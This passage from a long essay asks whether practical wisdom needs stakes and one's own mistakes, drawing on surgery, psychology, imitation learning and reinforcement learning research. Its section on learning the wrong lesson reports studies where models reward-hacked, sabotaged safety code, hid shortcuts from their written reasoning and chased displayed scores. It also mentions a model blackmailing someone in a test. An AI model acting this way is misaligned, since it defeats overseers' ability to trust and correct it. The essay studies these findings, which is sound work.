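More practice on the same sort of case wouldn't solve the problem, since it would give the model more chances to learn the signs. More lifelike cases should help, as they did in Cambridge, until the model learns to recognize those too. Giving the learner something to lose could easily make matters worse. A restaurant owner who will have to close if she fails an inspection has a strong reason to keep her kitchen clean, but an even stronger reason to find out when the inspector is coming.

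## Must the errors be the learner's own?

When the junior doctor's colleagues hear at the morning meeting how the old man died, they get the same facts she has. Most people would still expect her to learn more than they do, because she sent the daughter home. A defender of stakes could therefore accept that people can practise without real consequences, but hold that they have to learn from their own mistakes.

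### Surgeons and the patients they lost

In the late 1990s, some heart surgeons began doing bypass operations while the heart was still beating, which takes more dexterity than operating on a stopped heart. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) examined 6,516 of these operations, done by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years. They counted how many of each surgeon's earlier patients had survived the procedure and how many had died in hospital, and did the same for the other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count related to the next patient's risk of dying, after allowing for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

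Surgeons did 46% better for each standard deviation increase in their past successes, but 76% worse for each standard deviation increase in the number of patients they had lost. They did 37.5% better when their colleagues had lost more patients. If the same holds for conversations, the doctors at the morning meeting might learn more from the old man's death than the doctor who spoke to his daughter.

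KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which describes how people decide what caused an outcome. People like to think well of themselves, so they tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who loses a patient may conclude that the patient was too ill to save, while a colleague wonders whether the stitching was at fault and checks her own. The surgeons seemed to learn more from their own failures when they had more past successes, perhaps because one death then threatened their confidence less.

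The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no information about what the surgeons thought or how much they knew about each other's cases. The result for colleagues' failures is also statistically weak. About 3% of the patients died, or fewer than three per surgeon in ten years, and no surgeon could have prevented some of those deaths. A surgeon might also have lost several patients because he had begun to take harder cases, and kept losing patients for the same reason. KC and colleagues found no sign of this in the recorded risks, but they say they can't rule out changes the records missed.

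A later study was more encouraging. Sunkee Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues looked at more than 300 heart surgeons in California and found that they did learn from their own failures, but only until those failures passed a certain number. Surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn kept learning for longer.

### Tuning out

Surgery is a poor setting for studying why people fail to learn from failure, because a death shows that something went wrong but not what the surgeon should have done. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) avoided this problem in five experiments with 1,674 people. They asked questions with only two possible answers, so people told they were wrong could work out the right answer as surely as people told they were right. In one version, described by Chicago Booth, telemarketers had to say whether poor customer service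 costs American companies about $60 billion or about $90 billion a year.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found that people did worse on a later test of material they had got wrong than of material they had got right. This difference did not appear when people learned from others' failures. The researchers concluded that failing threatens people's self-regard, and that people protect themselves by paying less attention. If so, having something to lose can hinder learning.

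Critics have found a flaw in one of the tasks. As Fishbach (2026) describes the task in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, people see two symbols from an ancient script and guess which one stands for an animal. Later they have to say which one stands for an object that isn't alive. Someone who guesses the first symbol and ignores the feedback will still believe it is the animal, so she will pick the second as the lifeless object. This answer will be right only if her first guess was right, so she will seem to have learned from success and not from failure, even though she learned nothing in either case.

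*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* makes this objection and reports an experiment that produced the same pattern without giving people any feedback. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”* accepts that consistency explains the results of some such tasks, but denies that it explains the original ones. Fishbach's own later review allows that people in these experiments may be both tuning out an unpleasant message and finding it harder to switch to a new answer than to keep the old one. Only tuning out the message has anything to do with stakes.

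Other researchers have replicated the gap and found ways to close it. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,306 people. Most of the experiments repeated the original result, whether the task seemed easy or hard. The surgeons had nobody to explain the underlying rule to them after a death, but when people in these experiments got a short explanation of it after the feedback, the gap disappeared. In some conditions, those who had failed learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

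Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated*, also found that the gap shrank when the feedback corrected the mistake and, more surprisingly, when they framed the task in terms of losses. The prospect of a loss seems to have kept people's attention on the task, so stakes may not simply hinder learning.

The two kinds of stake may have opposite effects. A doctor who cares what happens to families has a reason to examine what she said to the daughter, but if she mainly needs to believe that she is a good doctor, she has a reason to avoid examining it. Most doctors have both motives, which may be why regret makes some people reflect and others defensive.

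### Guessing before being told

Psychologists who study memory have mostly compared making a mistake with not trying at all, and they find that people remember more after making a mistake. In *The Pretesting Effect*, people who guessed at answers before studying scored 61% on the final test, against 48% for people who only read the material. The guessers had expected to score 51%. Students generally underestimate the value of guessing. *The benefits of impossible tests* cites a survey in which 91% of students thought it moderately or very important to avoid making errors while studying.

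These results don't separate the effect of a learner's own errors from the effect of errors in general. That requires comparing people who give a wrong answer with people who hear it. Metcalfe and Xu (2017), in *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, made this comparison by putting three people at a time on a video call and asking them 90 general knowledge questions. In one condition, the experimenter named the person who had to answer before reading the question, so the other two didn't need to think of an answer. Everybody then heard the correct answer. Later, each person took a test on all the questions.

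In all three experiments, people remembered the answers better when they had answered the question themselves. After a week, they were 6 to 28 percentage points more likely to recall the correct answer after giving a wrong one than after hearing someone else give one. Staying silent when their turn came gave them no advantage. Metcalfe and Xu suggest that recalling a memory makes it easier to change for a short time, so a correction that arrives then can alter it. Someone who only listens may not have recalled anything.

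Prior knowledge could explain part of the difference between the effects of giving a wrong answer and hearing one. Someone who ventures a wrong answer usually knows a little about the subject, while someone who hears another person's wrong answer may know nothing about it. But the experimenters decided at random who answered which question, so the general advantage of answering for oneself is solid, at least for trivia. The participants were students who earned $10 and risked a moment's embarrassment, so this is decent evidence that people's own attempts can help even when they feel they have little to lose.

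*Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test* (Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study in a New York City school, where 175 thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds were preparing for an algebra exam that the state requires for graduation. For half of the after-school course, teachers taught eight ordinary lessons. For the other half, students took four short practice tests, and the teacher spent a lesson on their mistakes after each one.

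The students improved by about 13 percentage points on material from the ordinary lessons and 11 on material from the practice tests, too small a difference to mean much. But the teachers taught for only half as long when they used the practice tests, so the students gained more per hour of teaching, though they spent the same amount of time either way. Results also varied a lot between teachers. Two teachers concentrated on the most common mistakes, yet one got far better results. Recordings of the lessons suggested that discussing with students why they had gone wrong worked better than showing them the correct solution.

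Fishbach reconciles these findings with her own by pointing out that the studies compared failure with different things. People learn less from failing than from succeeding, but more from failing than from sitting and listening. Metcalfe (2017), in *Learning from errors*, concludes that people who need to perform well when the stakes are high should make and correct their errors while the stakes are low. Fishbach goes further and recommends making mistakes on purpose, which should keep them from hurting. The evidence for that is weaker, since *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* reports two unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the memory benefit of deliberate errors. A deliberate error may be too unlike a real one, because it doesn't expose anything the learner believed.

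### Why imitation breaks down

When an AI system learns only by imitating a good teacher, nobody corrects its own mistakes in context during training. Engineers learned long ago that this causes problems, for reasons unrelated to motivation or memory.

Suppose a program learns to steer a racing car by copying a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the track, so all the program's examples come from there. Sooner or later the program steers slightly too far left. The car is now somewhere the driver never went, and the program has no example of how to get back, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar.

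*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can multiply when a program learns by imitating a teacher. Let ε be the program's chance of making a mistake at any one step in the situations its teacher gets into, and let *T* be the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the program would make about *T*ε of them in all. But because mistakes lead the program into unfamiliar situations, where it may make more, the only general guarantee is that it will make no more than *T*²ε.

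With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, *T*²ε is 100 × 100 × 0.01, or 100 mistakes. This guarantees nothing, since nobody can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. The real number is usually lower. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a program learns from correct sequences to predict each item from the one before it, but in use it has to rely on its own previous answer. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for a program that was wrong 1% of the time in training.

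Their remedy, DAgger, brings the learner's own errors into the training. The program first copies the expert, as before. Then the program drives, and the expert goes through the situations it got into and marks what she would have done in each. The developers add these corrections to the original examples, retrain the program on the whole collection, and let it drive again. After several rounds, the collection covers the kinds of trouble this learner gets into.

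If a program trained this way errs 1% of the time in the situations it creates for itself, the guarantee becomes *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could correct any mistake at once, *u* would be 1, and the limit over 100 steps would be 1 × 100 × 0.01, or one mistake. In tests by Ross and colleagues, the method did better than earlier ones on both a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*

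The better guarantee depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong action ruins everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. The doctor could quickly repair a clumsy phrase, but once the daughter had gone home and the old man had died, no expert could have put things right. When a mistake can't be repaired, the learner needs to get the first step right, and good examples may help her with that as much as her own attempts do.

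The same problem arises in conversations as in driving. A trainee who shadows an excellent consultant may never hear a daughter ask angrily why she was told something different before, because the consultant doesn't contradict herself. The first time the trainee says something careless, she will have to recover from it without having seen how. The consultant could show her, but only after finding out which careless things this trainee tends to say.

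### The passenger's problem

Perhaps the imitator only needs more varied examples, including some of failure. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested whether watching somebody else's mistakes is as good as making one's own in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal that controlled the movement learned to see properly.

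Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of programs to play Atari video games. Each program had a neural network that estimated how many points each possible move would eventually earn, and when playing, it usually chose the move with the highest estimate. During training, only the active program in each pair played, and the passive one learned from the active one's games. Both had the same design and learning rule, and trained on the same moves and scores in the same order.

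The active programs learned to play, and the passive ones generally didn't. The researchers repeated this on 57 games, and on average the two programs ended up rating different moves best in more than three-quarters of the situations they met.

Their explanation is that the passive program can misjudge moves that the active program seldom makes. Suppose the passive program wrongly estimates that jumping off a ledge earns points. The active program doesn't make this error and hardly ever jumps, so the games they both learn from contain almost no evidence against the estimate. When the passive program is then allowed to play, it jumps. If the active program had made the same error, it would have jumped during training, lost points and lowered its estimate.

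In a harsher version, the researchers copied a program that already played well. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. The copy rapidly got worse at all but the easiest games, and more training on the same material made it play even worse. Passive learners did much better when they generated 10% to 20% of their training material themselves, and a passive learner that generated half did as well as the active one.

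This experiment separates the pain of a mistake from the fact of having made it, which defenders of stakes often treat as one thing. Both programs received every gain and loss of points, and there is no reason to think that either felt them. They differed only in whose choices had produced the games. So a learner can benefit from having made the choices itself, even if it feels no pain when they go wrong.

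A learner's own attempts help because they reveal what that learner has got wrong, and anything else that reveals it should help too. The passive programs did better when the active one made more random moves, because the games then included the results of more bad moves. They did much better when they could copy the active program's estimate for every possible move, including the ones it rejected, though in some games they still did worse than the active program. A consultant does something similar for her trainee when she explains why she didn't offer the daughter comfort.

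Atari programs start out knowing nothing, but a language model has already read about many ledges, so it probably needs less of its own experience to correct a false belief of this kind. How much less is hard to judge from video games.

### On-policy training

Researchers call training on the learner's own attempts "on-policy", since a policy is the learner's current way of choosing what to do. Reinforcement learning of language models is usually on-policy, while supervised fine-tuning usually relies on answers the model didn't produce.

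*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language models and on models that control robots. When both methods taught a new task about equally well, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far training had shifted its answers on the new task from those it gave before.

Reinforcement learning can change a model less than imitation does. Suppose a model already has two good ways to tell a family that the night is uncertain. It uses one in half of its answers and the other in one answer out of a hundred, and both would get full marks. In reinforcement learning, the common one appears fifty times as often among the model's attempts, so training mostly strengthens it and the model changes little. Training the model to imitate examples written in the rare way requires a much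 larger change, which may also affect answers that have nothing to do with families.

Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in other ways, such as how it uses the scores. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested these differences separately and found that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own attempts. Much of the benefit remained even when the model produced new attempts only at the start of each pass through the training material. The paper concludes that a model's own output is safer to learn from than text from the internet or the experience of other AI systems, though no theory yet fully explains the effect.

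Neither paper measured judgment. Still, practical wisdom draws on everything a person knows, and a learner that became frank with families but forgot how to be patient with them would be no wiser. The results may also help explain why Claude learned so much from imitating advice on users' dilemmas. Claude had written and revised that advice itself, so it was probably closer to Claude's own attempts than a physician's advice would have been.

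### Learning the wrong lesson

A learner that learns from its own attempts, keeping whatever scores well, may quickly discover how to cheat, which rarely happens when a learner copies honest work. Engineers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, without doing the task properly.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early so that the tests appear to pass. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. For instance, when they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage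 the work.

The researchers could largely prevent this by telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in this setting. The model kept using the tricks, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The acts and scores were of the same kind as before, but the model learned something different because the instructions described the acts differently. The score showed only that a trick worked, and the lesson the model drew about how to behave elsewhere seems to have depended on whether the trick counted as cheating.

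Punishment can mislead a learner too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Afterwards, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only its reasoning might have thought its behavior had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

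The concealment followed from penalizing the admission. It didn't require shame or fear, which the model didn't feel, as far as anyone knows. Hospitals can make the same mistake with people. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the junior doctors who found their institution judgmental reported more defensive changes. A doctor who gets into trouble each time she reports an error, and never when she keeps quiet, learns to keep quiet, even though she is learning from the consequences of her own acts.

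The thanks of families she has reassured could mislead her just as badly. She would do better to rehearse with a colleague playing the daughter while the consultant listens and corrects her. The mistakes would still be her own, but the real daughter would not be there to hear them.

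## Does a lifetime of experience make people wiser?

A month of such rehearsals might make the junior doctor much better with families, but few people would then call her wise. Aristotle thought that young people lack practical wisdom because experience takes years to gain. If wisdom depends on the years themselves, developers can't make up for them with better feedback or examples. But people can do something for forty years and learn very little, or learn the wrong thing.

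### When experience deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts he admired, such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. Much of Daniel Kahneman's research showed how intuition goes wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

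In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions only under two conditions. First, the situation must contain reliable clues, even if nobody can say what they are. Second, people must be able to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has been to hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn it. Share prices don't give such reliable signs, because if public information reliably predicted a price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. People can learn from imperfect clues, as good poker players do even though they lose plenty of hands. But without useful clues, more years of experience don't help. When Philip Tetlock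 studied long-term political forecasts, highly educated experts with long careers did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions develops only under certain conditions. One part of a person's job may meet those conditions while another does not. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. People often feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions, so Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by whether the situation was predictable and whether the person had a real chance to learn it, rather than by how confident the person feels.

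Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their field, and suggest that personal risk may be part of the reason. This supports the view that practical wisdom requires consequences that matter to the learner, since people who face direct consequences for their errors seem to know the limits of their expertise. But they also have standard methods and clear feedback, which could explain it just as well.

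### Feedback that misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and wicked if its feedback is missing or biased (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she forecasts rain for tomorrow and then sees whether it rains.

One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked learning environment, which Kahneman and Klein repeat, involves an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Another twenty years on the ward would have made him more confident in his intuition while he infected more people.

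Hogarth and two colleagues later described the difference by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match closely, and wicked if they don't (abstract quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*).

The junior doctor's work partly meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition. She can't know whether a particular old man will die on a particular night, but patients who rally relapse at a fairly stable rate, and relatives often show what they are planning by what they do with their coats. The second condition is harder to meet, because she hears mostly from grateful families and less from the families who most need her to get it right.

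Feedback on moral mistakes is often even worse. The person who did wrong has a reason to keep quiet, and most of the doctors in Wu and colleagues' survey had not told patients or families about their mistakes. The people harmed may be afraid to speak up, or may not know they were harmed. A manager who bullies his staff can be told for thirty years that his office is happy, because the employees he made unhappy have left.

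Success can also hide wrongdoing. A salesman who talks people into bad pensions soon gets his bonus, but his customers don't find out the pensions are bad until they retire. He has plenty at stake and gets quick, clear feedback, so over a long career he will become very good at selling them. He won't learn that he has wronged anyone unless he asks the customers or someone asks them for him.

### Years in medical practice

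If long experience generally improved judgment, more experienced doctors should give better care. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles that reported 62 sets of results. In 32 of the 62, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no better on the rest. In only two did they do better on some or all measures without doing worse on any.

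All 12 studies that tested knowledge found that older doctors knew less. The strongest study of patients' outcomes covered 39,007 heart attack patients treated by 4,546 doctors. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and several characteristics of the doctors and hospitals, the researchers found that mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had graduated.

Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn a set of methods during training and don't update it often enough. The review also compares doctors from different generations, so today's young doctors may not decline in the same way. Most of the studies measured doctors' knowledge or whether they followed current standards. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that older doctors may have better judgment in complicated cases, or be better at the humane side of medicine, and that nobody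 had rigorously tested this. Their review therefore leaves out most of what the daughter needed from the junior doctor.

Later reviews are more favourable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 newer sets of results, of which 43% favoured experienced doctors at least in part, 35% showed no relationship and 22% went at least partly against them. More experience was associated with safer care, mainly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that patients of older surgeons were generally less likely to die, though the results for deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent. Its only three studies of doctors who don't operate suggested that younger doctors had fewer patient deaths. All 17 studies in the review had at least a moderate risk of bias.

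Kahneman and Klein would predict roughly this pattern. A surgeon who cuts in the wrong place sees the blood at once, while a physician who prescribes an outdated drug may never find out that a newer one would have saved the patient. But the pattern could have other causes, such as weaker surgeons giving up surgery early.

### Age and wise reasoning

Psychologists have also tried to measure wisdom directly. In the 1980s and 1990s, Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues in Berlin asked people to think aloud about difficult problems. In one, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married straight away. People who simply say that fifteen is far too young score low, while those who agree that it usually is, but ask whether the girl is dying, has lost her parents or lives in a country with different customs, score higher.

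Trained raters scored the answers on five criteria, which *Imagining and building wise machines* summarizes. Two are knowledge of life and human nature, and knowledge of ways to deal with life's problems. The other three are whether the person considers the social context, differences in people's values, and uncertainty.

Scores rose steeply through adolescence, which fits Aristotle's remark about the young. But among more than 500 adults, from their twenties into old age, older people scored no higher on average than younger ones. Clinical psychologists did better than people in other professions, perhaps because their work gives them practice with such problems, or because psychologists had designed the test. In another experiment, people did much better if they first discussed the problem with someone they knew and then had time to think, or if they only imagined the discussion for a few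 minutes.

The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues got a different result in *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010). They recruited 247 people in Michigan, aged 25 and over, and gave them stories about conflicts between groups in other countries. About 200 came back to read letters to an advice column about personal quarrels. The participants predicted how each conflict would unfold, and the researchers scored their answers on six criteria, including considering other people's perspectives, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and looking for compromise (PsyPost's *Does wisdom really come with age?* lists all six). People over 60 scored highest, even though they did worse than younger participants on tests of quick abstract reasoning.

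The advantage doesn't appear everywhere. In *Aging and Wisdom*, Grossmann, Karasawa and colleagues gave similar stories to random samples of Americans and Japanese. Scores rose with age among the Americans but not among the Japanese, whose younger adults already did better than young Americans. Japanese people generally try harder to keep the peace, so they may learn these habits earlier. If so, what people have had to practise matters more than how long they have lived. Like the studies of doctors, this study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people through life.

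*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) points out that the conflicts in the 2010 study also belonged to other people. Grossmann and Kross asked younger and older adults to think about a betrayal by a friend or relative that had happened either to them or to someone else. *The (Paradoxical) Wisdom of Solomon*, by Herbert, reports that the older adults did no better than the younger ones. Both groups reasoned more wisely about other people's troubles than about their own, and both improved when they thought about their own trouble from a distance, as if it had happened to somebody else.

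Having something at stake seems to have made people reason worse about the betrayal. They may still have learned just as much from it later, but the finding suggests that someone who has been hurt needs a little distance to see what she can learn from it.

None of these tests measures what people do. The wisdom researcher Judith Glück writes that she could probably give a high-scoring answer to a difficult problem, yet in some family quarrels and pointless meetings she shouts and slams doors, or would like to.

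Another weakness of Grossmann's criteria is that they reward compromise, which isn't always wise. In a dispute between a slave owner and the people he had enslaved, someone could get a high score by considering both sides, admitting how little she knew, and proposing a compromise, even though her answer would be terrible.

### Examining a hard experience

If age alone doesn't make people wise, how they deal with hard experiences may matter. Glück and the psychologist Susan Bluck proposed that such experiences make people wiser only if they have the right resources. *Imagining and building wise machines* lists these as the ability to cope with uncertainty and manage emotions, openness to new experiences and perspectives, and a habit of reflection.

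In 2017, Nic Weststrate and Glück studied how people think about difficult events in their lives. Some people explore an event, asking what it meant, what part they played in it and how it changed them. Others mainly look for a happy ending, such as a divorce that turned out for the best. People who explored scored higher on measures of wisdom, while those who found a happy ending tended to be better adjusted but did not score higher on wisdom.

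These results are correlations, and people who are already wise may tell more searching stories. The measures may also overlap, since both give higher scores to people who talk thoughtfully. Still, the findings suggest that two people can suffer the same loss and learn very different amounts from it. They don't show whether people have to suffer a loss themselves to learn from it, because all the participants were describing their own lives. To find out, researchers would have to ask some people to explore somebody else's loss just as carefully and measure how much they learned.

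### Many lives or one

A language model has learned from the writing of many people who have lived for sixty years. The junior doctor will sit with the families of perhaps a few hundred dying patients in her career, while a model has probably learned from the accounts of many thousands of such families, including complaints they never made to their doctors. This breadth could make up for some of the feedback she is missing.

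People can pass on part of what experience has taught them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, but couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified the clues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a course around these clues, so new nurses could start with what others had taken years to notice.

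A formula that imitates someone's judgment can even be more accurate than the person. In another study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians looked at personality test scores from 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher made a simple formula that imitated each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because people judge the same case differently on different occasions and a formula doesn't. But the formulas were given a short list of scores, and much of the difficulty in the corridor is noticing which facts matter.

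Written accounts also have gaps. Few people write about a conversation that went well enough, and people whom a bully has frightened into silence may never write about him. Most accounts of a death come from people who already know the outcome, so the warning signs look clearer in them than they did at the bedside. In Hogarth's terms, the setting where the model learns doesn't match the setting where people use it.

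A doctor who stays on one ward for twenty years also has continuity. If she misleads a family in October, the experience has changed her by the time she meets the next family in November. When a user follows a model's overly optimistic advice and it turns out badly, the model usually receives no information about the outcome, and its parameters are still the same a month later.

### Keeping a note and being changed

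Many AI products now have a memory, which usually works by storing notes. A program saves a line such as "the user's father is in hospital" and later adds it to the text the model is working from. The note can change the model's answer without changing the model itself. If someone deletes the note, the model responds as if the earlier conversation had never happened.

An event can change a person even if they don't remember it. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with severe amnesia who forgot him each time he left. He once hid a pin in his hand and pricked her as they shook hands. The next time he offered his hand she pulled hers away, although she didn't remember being pricked. A model with a stored note is in roughly the opposite position, because it can consult a record of an event that didn't change it.

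A note helps only when the program finds it and the model applies it correctly. A note of the consultant's rule about one good evening might not come up when a son in Sydney asks whether to fly home. Retrieving it requires recognizing that the two situations are alike, which is a large part of what practical wisdom is supposed to do. A change in the parameters can affect the new case without any search. But people can read, correct or delete a note, while it is much harder to find out what a change in the parameters has done.

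Continual learning means training a model bit by bit on new experience while people are using it. In 2026 this is still mostly a research topic. Developers generally train a version, release it, and leave its parameters unchanged, though they may use some of its conversations to train the next version.

The main technical difficulty is that new training can damage what a model learned before. In 2025, researchers at MIT had a language model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. Afterwards it could answer more questions about the passage without seeing it, but it got worse on earlier passages as the researchers added new ones. Training a model on its own attempts causes less forgetting than training it to imitate examples, but that alone doesn't give it the equivalent of twenty years' experience on a ward. *Imagining and building wise machines* suggests, as one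 of its more speculative ideas, setting aside time for AI systems to review earlier work and consolidate what they learned.

For now, developers provide much of the continuity between one model's mistakes and what later models learn from them. After Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed Kyle in the test, Kutasov and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong, decided what it meant, and changed the training, which benefited later models.

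### Machines that check their own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and nine other researchers argue that AI systems mainly lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and adjust their own reasoning. In their view, wisdom has two levels. The first is a set of strategies for dealing with problems, including rules of thumb, stories and formal calculation. The second is metacognition, which people need because the strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost".

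On this account, metacognition prompts people to get information they are missing, helps them choose between strategies, and makes them check that the result isn't absurd. One of the paper's examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much less experienced colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Similarly, before telling the daughter to go home, the junior doctor could have realized that she had rarely found out what happened to patients after an evening like this one, and asked the consultant.

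Johnson, Grossmann and their colleagues suspect that people get most of their strategies from experience, but that metacognitive abilities come mainly from evolution. They offer this as a starting point and accept that culture and reflection also play a part. If they are right, experience alone probably won't give a machine these abilities.

Ordinary training adds to the problem because it usually scores the answer and not the reasoning behind it, so a model can score well for the wrong reasons. The paper suggests training a model first to recognize when a situation calls for humility, for instance, and then to act humbly. Alternatively, developers could reward it only when it picks the right strategy and gives the right answer. The paper also raises the possibility that no amount of training may be enough for models built as they are now.

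That comparison may be too pessimistic. Several of the cited studies on models' poor grasp of their own limits date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A more lasting difficulty is that developers mostly see what a model writes about its reasoning, which may not match how it reached the answer. Google's accidental penalty led a model to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts, and a reward for humility could similarly teach a model to write "I may be wrong" without making it more careful.

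The researchers propose testing wise machines with new versions of the dilemmas that psychologists give to people. Such tests would be useful, but they would miss in machines what Glück says the dilemmas miss in people. The preprint of *Imagining and building wise machines* accepts that no test can replace dealing with the real world, and recommends introducing such systems slowly.

A learner that checks its own reasoning also has to know when checking is worth the trouble. A junior doctor, for example, can't ring the consultant about everything. If she is 80% sure that an elderly patient will live through the night, she can order his breakfast, because the worst outcome is a wasted meal. She needs to be much surer before she sends his daughter home, because the daughter might miss his death.

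## Can a machine have anything at stake?

The doctor is more careful about the daughter than about the breakfast because the daughter matters more to her. A developer can train a model to take similar care by, for example, deducting one point for a wasted breakfast and a thousand for a relative who misses a death. If losing points counts as having something at stake, every model trained by reinforcement learning already has stakes. Otherwise, anyone who thinks wisdom requires stakes has to say what would count and whether engineers could build it.

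### Is reward already a stake?

Like pleasure and pain in people, reward makes some actions more common and others rarer. It may also connect with something like doing well or badly. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained several language models in a maze that had no emotional meaning. They found the patterns of activity that went with rewarded and punished routes, then strengthened those patterns during unrelated tasks. The punishment pattern resembled the patterns for negative emotions, and strengthening it made the models describe themselves more negatively and made words about failure more likely. The researchers conclude that the training drew on an estimate the models already had of how well or badly they were doing relative to their goals.

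But a system can estimate how it is doing without having anything to lose. AlphaZero estimated who was winning throughout every game, and Haugeland's remark that chess machines don't give a damn still seems to fit it. Language models were also trained on many unhappy accounts of failure, which could explain why a pattern for punishment resembles one for misery.

*Reward is not the optimization target* gives the standard reply, that reward shapes a network without becoming something the network values. If developers reward a robot for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever made it recognize the litter, go to it and put it in the bin. The robot may end up seeking litter with no interest in reward, and a language model may likewise have none in its score.

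This reply shows that a trained model needn't pursue its score, but some models do. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) studied models that are shown a running measure of their own success, such as a balance or a dashboard. It found that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue the displayed number over the real task, even in kinds of work it wasn't trained on.

A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a good one, because both do the same thing whenever the right answer scores best. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by training a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model then has to choose between what it expects the grader to reward and what users or developers want.

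Even a model that clearly tried to raise its score would have the wrong stake for practical wisdom. Like the doctor who fears a complaint, it would be trying to protect its own record rather than to make the daughter's evening go well.

### Machines that have to look after themselves

The best-known proposal for giving machines a better kind of stake comes from Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Antonio Damasio is one of the neuroscientists behind the somatic marker hypothesis, which the Iowa researchers tested with the card game. He and Kingson Man point out that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are.

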